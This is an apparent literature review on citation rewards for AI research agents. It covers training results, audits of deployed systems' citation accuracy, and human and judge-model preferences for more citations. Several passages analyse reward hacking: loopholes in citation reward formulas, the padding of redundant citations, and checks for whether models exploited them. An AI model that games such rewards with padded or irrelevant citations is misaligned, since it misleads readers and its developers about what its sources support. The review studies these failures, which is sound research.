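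The imitation stage was much smaller than DR Tulu's, with only 200 examples from GPT-5.1, and reinforcement learning lasted 140 steps. The scores on ScholarQA-CS2 were:

| DeepRubric-8B checkpoint | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of imitation stage | 83.9 | 61.4 | 78.4 |
| Step 75 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.3 |
| Step 140 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.4 |

Recall rose by almost 11 points in the first 75 steps and then stopped, while precision kept rising slowly. Content coverage also improved, so there is no sign of claim dropping here either. The citation gains could have come from better-chosen sources, more sources per claim, or a mix of the two. The reward includes a small bonus for using more sources, so the number of sources may well have risen modestly, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

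Their ablations don't help with this question, because every version used the same citation reward and the published results are overall benchmark scores. The versions differed in the source of the criteria, such as a language model's memory or a simple search, and in how the criteria were revised.

They also had three evaluators compare 30 pairs of reports from DeepRubric and DR Tulu, without telling them which model wrote which. By majority vote, DeepRubric had the better citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu in 7, with 12 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The evaluators judged whether citations were present, relevant and correctly attributed, so they had reason to mark down an irrelevant source but not a redundant one. Since both models trained with nearly the same citation reward, the comparison couldn't reveal a fault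 the reward caused in both.

### Counting references during training

Published training curves for research agents tend to cover other quantities. Shao and colleagues plot reward, output length and the number of tool calls. *SciLENS* (2026), on a scientific research agent, tracks reward and the number of tool calls over 1,200 steps. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), whose criteria take citations into account, gives scores for the quality of the finished reports.

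Tool calls matter for interpreting any future count of citations, because an agent that finds more sources has more to cite and could add citations without padding. In SciLENS, tool calls fell at first, then rose to a peak of nearly 58 per task before declining again. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes a useful comparison, an agent trained with rewards for report quality, tool use and format but not for citations. If citations per claim rose as much in such an agent, the citation reward would be an unlikely cause.

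A Stanford student project did count references during training, though for a different task. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with references from memory, without any search. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The reward was

(real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

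and an answer with no references scored −1. Before training, the model had invented 85.5% of its references. At the best checkpoint, after 750 steps, this had fallen to 76.7%.

The number of references per answer rose only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. Goyal also checked for other signs of reward hacking and found no sentence with four or more citations at any checkpoint, no increase in duplicates, and no small set of references that the model reused across questions.

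The formula gave the model some incentive to add references. Its main part is an average, like ALCE's precision, and only 14.5% of references were real at the start, so even one with a 20% chance of being real was worth adding. The model could have raised its score more easily by not citing at all, since an answer without references scored −1, compared with the model's average of −1.56 before training and −1.31 at the best checkpoint. In Goyal's run, the model did neither to any great extent. It may not have learned to exploit the second loophole because it rarely wrote answers without references in the first place.

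Goyal emphasizes the answers that earned a positive reward. Before training, these averaged only 2.5 references, which suggests that they scored well by citing little. At the best checkpoint, they averaged 7.5. But the comparison is between only three answers and four (1.9% and 2.5% of the 160 test answers).

The 160 answers came from only 40 questions, and Goyal trained with a single random seed. The task also lacks the main incentive for padding, which is that citing several sources for a doubtful claim makes it more likely that one of them supports it. The reward checked whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the sentence.

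References can also get worse while their number stays the same. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which don't answer the question.

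## How many citations deployed systems attach, and how many hold up

Few teams have counted citations during training, but several have counted and checked them in finished products. If over-citing were common, systems that cite more should have a larger share of citations that fail to support the text or add nothing to it. Some audits show this pattern and others show the reverse, partly because their counting methods differ.

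### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four commercial search engines that wrote cited answers. Paid annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, then judged whether the cited pages supported it.

| Search engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
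|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to. Missing citations were as much of a problem as bad ones. YouChat's citations supported only one statement in nine, although nearly two-thirds of them supported the statement they were attached to, so it evidently left most statements uncited.

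The engines with higher precision seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96 across the four engines' averages. Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation between recall and usefulness, but the same averages put it at about −0.53. If YouChat is excluded, usefulness rises with recall. Four data points are too few to establish either relationship.

They attribute the precision result to copying, not the number of citations. Bing Chat's statements were the closest to their sources' wording, which makes a citation accurate even when the statement doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution.

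### Accuracy and volume in DeepResearch Bench

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 research tasks from 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model extracts each statement from a report along with the web page it cites, and decides whether the page supports the statement. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one. This produces two measures:

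- **Citation accuracy** is the share of these statement-page pairs in which the page supports the statement.
- **Effective citations** is the average number of supported pairs per task.

Citation accuracy is a form of precision. The number of effective citations measures volume, since a supported pair adds one and an unsupported pair subtracts nothing. If a developer used it as a training reward, the break-even probability would be 0. Suppose a report has 40 citations and 36 hold up. Adding 60 doubtful citations, of which a third hold up, raises the number of effective citations from 36 to 56 while accuracy falls from 90% to 56%. Two pages cited for the same fact also count twice, because the rule against duplicates applies only within one page.

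The table lists the four deep research agents, then three of the twelve language models that Du and colleagues tested with ordinary search tools. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the other two.

| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations per task | Failed citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6 | 8.2 | 2 |
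| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4 | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0 | 40.8 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7 | 32.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8 | 32.9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 88.4 | 4.8 | 1 |

Among the four agents, the two with the most effective citations have the lowest accuracy. The twelve search models don't show this trade-off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second among them on both measures, and a Perplexity reasoning model did badly on both, with 39% accuracy and 8 effective citations. The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than three times as many effective citations as the search version, at almost the same accuracy, but it also had about 25 failed citations per report, compared with 7 for the search version.

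### Counting unnecessary sources

Neither measure shows whether a supported citation adds anything. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tried to measure this with 303 questions, some on debated issues and some from experts. Their program splits an answer into statements and makes two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system lists. One grid marks which sources each statement cites. In the other, a language-model judge marks which sources support it, whether or not the answer cites them there. Three of their scores come from these grids:

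- **Citation accuracy** is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- **Citation thoroughness** is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites.
- **Source necessity** is the share of listed sources that are needed to support every statement that has support.

Listing redundant sources lowers source necessity, but citing them raises thoroughness. If five listed sources each support a one-sentence answer, citing all five gives a thoroughness of 100% and citing one gives 20%. Source necessity is 20% either way, because only one of the five is needed. A training reward based on thoroughness would directly encourage redundant citations.

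These are the results from August 2025:

| System | Sources listed | Citations per statement | Accuracy (%) | Thoroughness (%) | Necessity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 1.4 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 0.8 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 with search | 13.5 | 0.4 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 32.8 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 0.3 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 31.2 |
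| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 0.2 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 0.2 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 33.1 |

The two systems that cited most densely had the highest scores on all three measures, the opposite of what we would expect if dense citation were a sign of padding. Some systems listed many sources that their answers never cited, including 66% of YouChat's sources and 52% of those from GPT-5 with search. A reader who sees a long source list may therefore overestimate how much of it the answer uses.

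The necessity scores are less reliable than they look because the paper's worked example doesn't match the algorithm that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues name. The example finds the smallest set of sources that supports every supported statement, but the algorithm finds the smallest set of statements and sources that includes at least one end of every link between a statement and a source. If three sources each support the same ten statements, the algorithm's set contains all three sources, although one would be enough. This would hide redundancy most in answers with far more statements than sources, such as those from GPT-5 deep research, which averaged 142 statements.

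Some of the published averages also conflict. YouChat's figures imply about 36 necessary sources but only about six relevant statements with support, and a minimal set of sources never needs more sources than there are statements to support. Gemini's figures imply about five citations per answer but 28 cited sources. Multiplying averages is imprecise but unlikely to produce gaps this large. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. DeepTRACE is therefore more useful for defining surplus sources than for measuring how many there are.

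### Two audits from 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the cited links worked, and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on the same subject as the claim. But the pages supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. So a failed citation typically links to a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. DR Tulu's citation reward would not penalize citing such a page if another source supported the claim.

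Their fact check is strict, which probably explains part of the gap between these figures and the 78% to 90% that the agents scored in DeepResearch Bench. It judges each source separately, so two sources that each support half of a claim both fail. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and it fails a citation if the judge is uncertain. For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and it is unclear from the paper whether the fact check had the same limit. Such a limit would matter a great deal, since *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that checking only the start of a source inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

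Onweller and colleagues conclude that companies whose models cite more have lower factual accuracy, and suggest that citing selectively may work better than citing exhaustively. The evidence for this is thin. They say OpenAI's models cite the most but give a total for only one of them, GPT-5 Mini, which had 1,272 cited statements. The companies' accuracy ranges also overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 58.8%, higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 51.8%.

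The paper's experiment on search depth is more informative. When the maximum number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment varied how much the models could search, not how much they cited, and the paper doesn't report how many citations they attached at each depth. Still, it shows that citation accuracy can fall sharply without any change in training. Someone who saw only the reports from the deepest searches might blame a training reward that encouraged over-citation.

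*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked whether the web addresses cited in reports from ten DeepResearch Bench systems exist, but not whether the pages support the claims. Gemini's deep research agent cited 113 addresses per query and OpenAI's cited 41, while the search models cited between 3 and 24. An address counted as invented if it didn't open and a large web archive had no record of it. By this test, the two agents invented 10.7% of their addresses and the search models 4.8%.

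Gemini accounts for most of that difference. Its agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a smaller share than any of the four OpenAI search models, which cited three or four addresses per query. In a second test, on ExpertQA, GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 addresses per question, of which 8.5% didn't open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, of which 9.4% didn't open, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% didn't open. Rao and colleagues conclude that systems that cite more are, if anything, less reliable. Their data show that giving more citations doesn't make each one more reliable, but the differences between systems are too irregular to establish that it makes them less reliable.

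These audits mostly compare total citations per answer. A system's total may be high because it attaches several citations to each claim or because it writes a long report, and only the first can be padding in the sense used here. DeepTRACE counts citations per statement, and it found that systems with more citations per statement did better.

### Citation density on ScholarQA-CS2

Another way to allow for length is to divide the number of citations by the length of the answer. Shao and colleagues publish both numbers for five systems that cite, along with citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes this benchmark in a larger suite of tests for scientific research agents. The densities below are new calculations from Shao and colleagues' table, which doesn't state the unit of length. The unit is probably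 tokens.

| System | Length of answer | Citations | Citations per 1,000 units | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 1,311 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 29.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5 with search | 2,359 | 28.1 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,445 | 79.6 | 12.4 | 43.1 | 77.4 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 1,889 | 35.8 | 18.9 | 71.6 | 90.5 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 2,091 | 61.2 | 29.3 | 81.2 | 92.4 |

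OpenAI's agent attached the most citations, but its answers were so long that it cited no more densely than GPT-5 with search. Systems that cite more densely almost always have higher recall, as expected if the others leave many claims uncited. Precision doesn't fall as citation density rises. The two systems that cite most densely have the highest precision, more than 13 points above the next system.

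If the extra citations were mostly irrelevant, precision should drop as density rises, so the comparison is evidence against that kind of padding in these systems. It is weak evidence about redundant citations, since these don't lower precision. A system that kept repeating the same few sources, as DR Tulu did in its answer on the gene variant, would score high on both density and precision.

The comparison also covers only five systems, and the top two differ from the others in more than citation density. Ai2 ScholarQA is a fixed procedure built for scientific literature, with Claude Sonnet as its language model, and DR Tulu is a small model whose training rewarded citations. DR Tulu also cites the exact snippets it retrieved, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's agent give only web addresses, so Shao and colleagues had to download the text of those pages for the judge. A good citation can fail if the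 page doesn't load properly or the evidence is deep in a long text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used the same download service and got an error for about 15% of addresses.

Two rows may contain slightly wrong numbers. OpenAI's average of 79.6 citations matches its published overall score on this benchmark, but its four component scores average 76.9, so one of the 79.6s may be a copying error. DR Tulu's citation count probably comes from an earlier checkpoint than its scores, though the scores changed little between the two. Companies have since replaced the table's commercial models with newer ones, which may cite differently.

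### Why these counts can't identify the reward

DR Tulu is the only system in the density table whose developers have published its citation reward. Most companies don't disclose whether they reward citations, let alone how they weigh recall against precision, so if an audit found that a commercial system cited far too much, outsiders couldn't tell whether a reward had caused it.

Many other causes are possible, because the same model cites very differently in different settings. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-5 with its own search tool and with theirs. Citation precision fell from 67.8 with GPT-5's tool to 42.5 with theirs, and recall fell from 45.6 to 33.7. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 addresses per question in the ExpertQA test, but only 11.1 when Rao and colleagues added a tool for checking links. Differences in how they collected the addresses may explain part of that drop.

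Asking a system to revise a report can change the number of citations just as much. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's agent lost an average of 11.2 citations and 7 supported claims when it revised its reports. When the Sonar deep research agent reflected on its drafts and rewrote them, 68% of the new reports had no citations. DR Tulu was the most consistent of the agents tested. These changes happened without further training, and some are larger than the differences between systems that an auditor might attribute to a reward.

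A single audit also has no baseline. A citation reward might teach a model to attach more marginal citations while better search raises its overall precision, so the product would look better than its predecessor. Comparing successive versions would not separate the two effects, because companies can change the model, search tools and instructions at the same time. Separating them would require training runs with and without the citation reward, using the same search tools and instructions.

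## Whether readers and AI judges prefer more citations

A company can reward heavy citation without writing a formula for scoring citations. Many developers train a *reward model*, which learns from pairs of answers to predict the one people would choose, and use its prediction as the reward. If the people comparing answers like to see many citations, the reward model will give higher scores to heavily cited answers. Studies of such votes have found mixed results. Voters on a public website tended to choose answers with more citations, while voters who were researchers chose answers with fewer citations spread over more sources.

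### Votes from the public

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on a public website between March and May 2025. A visitor typed a question, two anonymous models with web search answered it side by side, and the visitor could vote for the better answer. The site gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,700 votes from users in 136 countries.

To estimate what made an answer win, they used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strength. They then added features of the answers themselves:

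log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (normalized difference between A and B in the feature)

A positive γ means that voters tend to choose the answer with more of the feature. γ was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is common in such models, a one-unit lead raises an even chance of winning to 55% for citations and 58% for length. The citation effect was largest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance.

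For about 800 of the conversations, they also downloaded the cited pages and had a Gemini model label each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, and contradicting ones had no significant effect. A reward model that learned these preferences exactly would encourage over-citing more than a recall reward does, because it would also reward irrelevant citations.

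But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, which could have several other explanations. A system that searches more thoroughly may both cite more and answer better. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when given a large amount of search results and 57.6% when given a medium amount. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, and the description of the 800-conversation analysis mentions no control for length.

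The "irrelevant" label also covered some claims that departed only slightly from what the page said, because the labeling model had no category for partial support. A voter might reasonably like such a citation, so the near-equal coefficients are weaker evidence that people like completely unrelated sources.

### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, and its first voters were 102 researchers. In the same kind of model, the number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), while irrelevant and contradicting ones hurt it.

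Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 SciArena votes in more detail, along with 169 votes by PhD-level annotators from a second dataset, ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but diversity is still 2. If it cites eight sources once each, diversity rises to 3.

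Their regression estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant, including length and how much of an answer's content the other answer lacks. On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same lead in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. On ResearchQA, the lead in citations lowered it by 6.5 points and the lead in diversity raised it by 11.7. The estimate of −6.5 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to just below 0.

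Hou and colleagues summarize this as a preference for more diverse but fewer citations. With diversity held constant, however, an answer gets more citations mainly by citing the same sources again. Adding a new source usually raises both diversity and the number of citations, so its effect depends on which matters more. An answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in both would lose about 2 points on SciArena and gain about 5 on ResearchQA. The results therefore suggest that researchers dislike repeated citations, but not that they dislike additional sources.

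DR Tulu's answer on the gene variant would probably lose votes for its repetition, which a precision reward doesn't penalize.

### Why the two groups of voters differ

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Search Arena's coefficient covers the number of cited sources and doesn't measure repetition separately. If people like new sources and dislike repeated ones, a single count could have a positive effect on one platform and almost none on another.

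The platforms also differ in how the models get their sources. In Search Arena, each system runs its own search, so a longer list of sources could be a sign of better research. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages, so neither has the advantage of a better search.

Researchers may also be better at noticing a citation that doesn't fit, which would explain why irrelevant citations lost votes on SciArena. But *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for AI-assisted science, reports that people comparing literature reviews consistently preferred the ones with more citations, especially when the counts were far apart. The paper calls this a visual bias, because evaluators seemed to associate frequent citation with authority. In its example, though, one review had only five citations, and a reader could reasonably reject it for covering too little.

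Citation format probably isn't the main cause. SciArena puts authors and years in the text, which makes repeated citations tedious to read, but most ResearchQA answers use bracketed numbers, and voters there showed the same preferences.

### Trust with no citations, one or five

None of these studies varied the citations while keeping the answer the same. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) came closer with a randomized experiment on 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and received ChatGPT's answers, cut to at most three sentences. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either links from a Google search for the answer's text or random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

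Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The researchers had expected trust to increase with the number of citations, and they suggest that one well-chosen source may be enough.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Search Arena votes. The number of citations stayed the same for each participant, whereas an arena voter sees two answers together and can notice that one has more citations. A voter may also prefer an answer because it offers more to read, without trusting it more. Training usually relies on comparisons, so a reward model could learn to favor extra citations even if they don't make an answer more convincing when it is read on its own.

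### What model judges reward

Human votes are expensive, so developers often have language models compare answers instead. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the SciArena and ResearchQA pairs. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning, with "n.s." marking effects that were not statistically significant.

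| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: number | SciArena: length | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: number | ResearchQA: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | n.s. | +11.7 | −6.5 | +21.4 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +7.8 | n.s. | +9.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | n.s. | +11.1 | +8.8 | n.s. | +11.2 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | n.s. | +9.4 | n.s. | n.s. | +5.9 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

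After controlling for diversity and length, no judge significantly preferred more citations, and Skywork strongly preferred fewer. But Llama, Gemma and Qwen favored longer answers in both datasets, so a policy trained on their preferences could learn to write more and, as a side effect, cite more. On SciArena, all four judges also rewarded diversity more than people did. The judges saw only the answers, not the sources, so they could give an irrelevant new source as much credit as a useful one.

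Another of their experiments shows how much the judges rely on appearance. They damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing its text. Wrong publication years, years in the future and scrambled titles each made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links so that each title led to the wrong page reduced their preference for it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges. A wrong link is probably worse than a wrong year for a reader trying to check a claim.

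Naboulsi's preference model is an even simpler judge. Its inputs were four surface features of an answer's citations: how many there were, how well they followed a standard format, how often they contained plausible author names, and how often they contained plausible journals or other venues. He trained it on answers from one family of models and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from another. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the finished assistant.

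| Pairs compared | Preference for the finished assistant |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 85.8% |
| Citation counts differ by at most one | 78.8% |
| Citation counts are equal | 51.6% |

Naboulsi added a comparison of answers with equal numbers of citations after seeing that the planned control still allowed an answer with no citations to be paired with an answer that had one. The judge rated 856 of the 904 equal-count pairs as ties, so Naboulsi concluded that quantity drove the preference. However, the base model averaged only 0.09 citations per answer and the finished assistant 1.31, so when counts could differ, the test mostly compared answers that had no citation with answers that had one or two. Like the trust experiment, it is better evidence about the value of a first citation than about the value of a fourth.

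The judge's training set was also half base-model answers and half answers from post-trained models, and the description doesn't mention human votes. The judge may have learned only to tell the two kinds apart by their citation counts. Its preference shows that a reward for visible citations would favor the post-trained models, but it doesn't show that people would favor them.

### Which sentences people want cited

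A citation count also doesn't show which sentences are cited. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) sorted 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged as problematic into eight categories, such as medical, vague, disputed or full of jargon. They asked 402 people to compare pairs of sentences from different categories and choose which needed a citation more. They kept 2,596 pairs after removing broken sentences. People chose the medical sentence over the other one 57% to 76% of the time, depending on the other sentence's category.

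Eleven language models judged the same pairs. The best agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The next table shows how often people and four of the models chose certain kinds of sentence when one was available.

| Sentence | People (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Llama 70B (%) | Mistral Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" on Wikipedia | 58.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 64.5 |
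| Contains a number | 61.9 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 48.0 |
| Contains a person's name | 51.7 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 41.3 | 43.9 |

The models over-selected sentences with a "citation needed" tag relative to people, by up to 27%. They under-selected sentences with numbers by up to 23% and those with names by up to 20%, though GPT-5 and Claude came close to the human rate for numbers. Ando and Harada attribute the over-selection of tagged sentences to training data, since the tag is very common on Wikipedia. But a Wikipedia editor had already decided that each of those sentences needed a source, so the models may have been agreeing with experienced editors rather than with less experienced annotators.

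Only one person judged each pair, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree. If they often disagree, even a perfect model couldn't score far above 60%. The forced choice also doesn't record whether a person wanted both sentences cited, or neither.

The researchers then trained five of the models on about half of the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred option without using a separate reward model. On the held-out pairs, agreement with people rose by 11.8% for the smallest Llama model, roughly from 50% to 56%, and by about 9% to 10% for Llama 3B and Mistral Large. It fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B and hardly changed for Mistral Small. Training can therefore change a model's judgments about what needs a source, but not reliably. The researchers didn't test whether the models would then place citations differently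 in their own answers.

These errors matter for a reward like DR Tulu's, in which a judge decides whether an uncited claim needs a citation. If the judge overlooks numbers and names, the policy could leave some of the most checkable facts uncited without penalty.

### Whether readers open the sources

Votes don't show whether a person opened a source before choosing an answer. In Search Arena, the similar coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations could mean that few voters checked the sources, or that those who did cared more about other qualities of the answer. The researchers in SciArena and ResearchQA had access to the cited sources, but we don't know whether they used them.

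Studies that track behavior find little checking:

- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 people in the United States for a month. They clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to Google's AI-written summaries.
- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that task, the students clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time for every system, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.
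- In the trust experiment, participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. Checking meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, so even fewer may have read a source.

The format of citations may discourage readers from checking them. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which proposes an interface that reveals evidence in stages, points out that the usual citation is only a number or label linked to a document. The reader has to find the relevant passage. Some readers may also see no need to check an answer to a trivial question.

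Participants in the trust experiment who saw five citations were more likely to check them than those who saw one. A longer list may make people want to check, or five numbers may just be easier to hit with a mouse. People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether they checked because they were suspicious or became suspicious after checking.

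### What an extra citation costs a reader

How much checking time an extra source adds depends on whether it supports the claim. If only one of a claim's *n* sources supports it and a reader opens them in random order, the reader has to open (*n* + 1)/2 pages on average to find the supporting one. That is one page for a single source, two for three sources and three for five. If no source supports the claim, the reader has to open all *n* to be sure, so an unsupported claim takes longer to expose when it is padded with irrelevant sources.

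Ando and Harada also argue that too many citations can reduce satisfaction and lead to worse decisions. They base this on older research on information overload, not on experiments with cited AI answers.

Most readers never open a source, so for them the larger risk is false confidence. The trust experiment supports this concern for the first citation, because even random links raised trust. When participants checked the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. There is much weaker evidence that additional irrelevant citations add to false confidence, because five citations raised trust no more than one did.

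Some extra sources are useful. A redundant source that supports the claim adds little work for readers, who can stop at the first if it satisfies them. It helps if the first page is paywalled or no longer exists, or if the reader distrusts its publisher. ALCE allows redundant citations partly because they can add credibility. Even a doubtful source can serve as a backup if someone reads it.

Corroboration also requires the sources to be independent. Two news sites that reprint the same press release provide no more evidence than one. Neither ALCE's precision score nor the diversity measure used by Hou and colleagues can detect this, because both count the two pages as separate sources. The value of a second independent source depends on how serious a mistake would be. It is probably worth the reading time for a drug dose, and medical claims are the ones people most wanted cited, but it adds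 little for a film's release date.

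## Other ways to limit marginal citations

No weighting of recall against precision cleanly separates second sources that help the reader from those that waste their time. Researchers have therefore tried other approaches, from limiting the number of citations to having a second model pick the citations after the answer is finished.

### Limits on the number of citations

ALCE allows at most three citations per sentence. This limits padding but leaves the incentive to over-cite in place, and a policy can get around the limit by splitting one sentence into two. The limit also prevents a sentence that compares four drugs and needs one trial for each from ever having full support, so the policy has to split it or drop it. Gao and colleagues applied the limit throughout, so their results don't show how much difference it made.

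*SelfCite*, the paper on citing individual sentences from a long text, includes a test of different limits. For each statement, an 8-billion-parameter model proposes ten sets of sentences to cite, and a scoring rule picks the best set. The rule ignores any set longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single long sentence. The researchers tried other limits on the same candidates:

| Limit (tokens) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Average citation length (tokens) |
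|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (original citations) | 60.8 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| 256 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 84.5 |
| 384 | 67.2 | 81.0 | 93.4 |
| 512 | 67.0 | 82.2 | 99.2 |
| None | 67.9 | 79.3 | 121.9 |

Without the usual limit, citations were 31% longer, but recall was only 0.7 points higher and precision was 1.7 points lower.

Other limits apply to the whole answer. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on agents that write peer reviews and rebuttals, describes a penalty for answers with more than 3.5 citations per distinct source, and typically allows two to five sources. The penalty targets repetition, but the ratio is an average, so an answer can overuse one source and still pass if it cites enough others only once. DR Tulu's answer on the gene variant had 39 citations to 14 snippets, a ratio of 2.8, and would pass despite its repetition. A limit of five sources would rule out that answer,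 but also most research reports.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a penalty instead of a limit to stop an agent from citing every document it retrieves. A judge model rates how well the cited documents cover the steps needed to reach the answer, then gives a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations. The training program rescales each score separately within the group of sampled answers, so a small penalty can count as much as a large one. For example, if only one answer in a group of eight has a penalty, its rescaled penalty is about 2.6, whether the original was 0.25 or 1.

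### Taking the source away

The simplest removal test deletes one citation at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still support the sentence. If they do, the deleted citation gets no credit. This catches irrelevant sources while still crediting two sources that each support half of a sentence.

But this test rejects good sources that agree with each other. If A and B each support the whole sentence, removing either one leaves the sentence supported, so neither earns a reward, although either would pass if cited alone. ALCE's precision score uses the same test but exempts any citation that supports the sentence on its own.

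SelfCite removes all the cited text at once, and removes it from what the model can read. Its reward is

log p(statement | cited text only) − log p(statement | full text without the cited text),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the statement it has already written. The reward is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text is not.

This reverses the result for redundant sources. Suppose passages A and B each support a statement and the rest of the text is unrelated. The model gives the statement a probability of 0.5 if it can see A or B, and 0.05 if it can see neither. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

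| Cited text | Deleting one citation at a time | SelfCite's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | A passes | 0 |
| A and B | both fail | 2.3 |
| A, B and an unrelated passage | all three fail | 2.3 |
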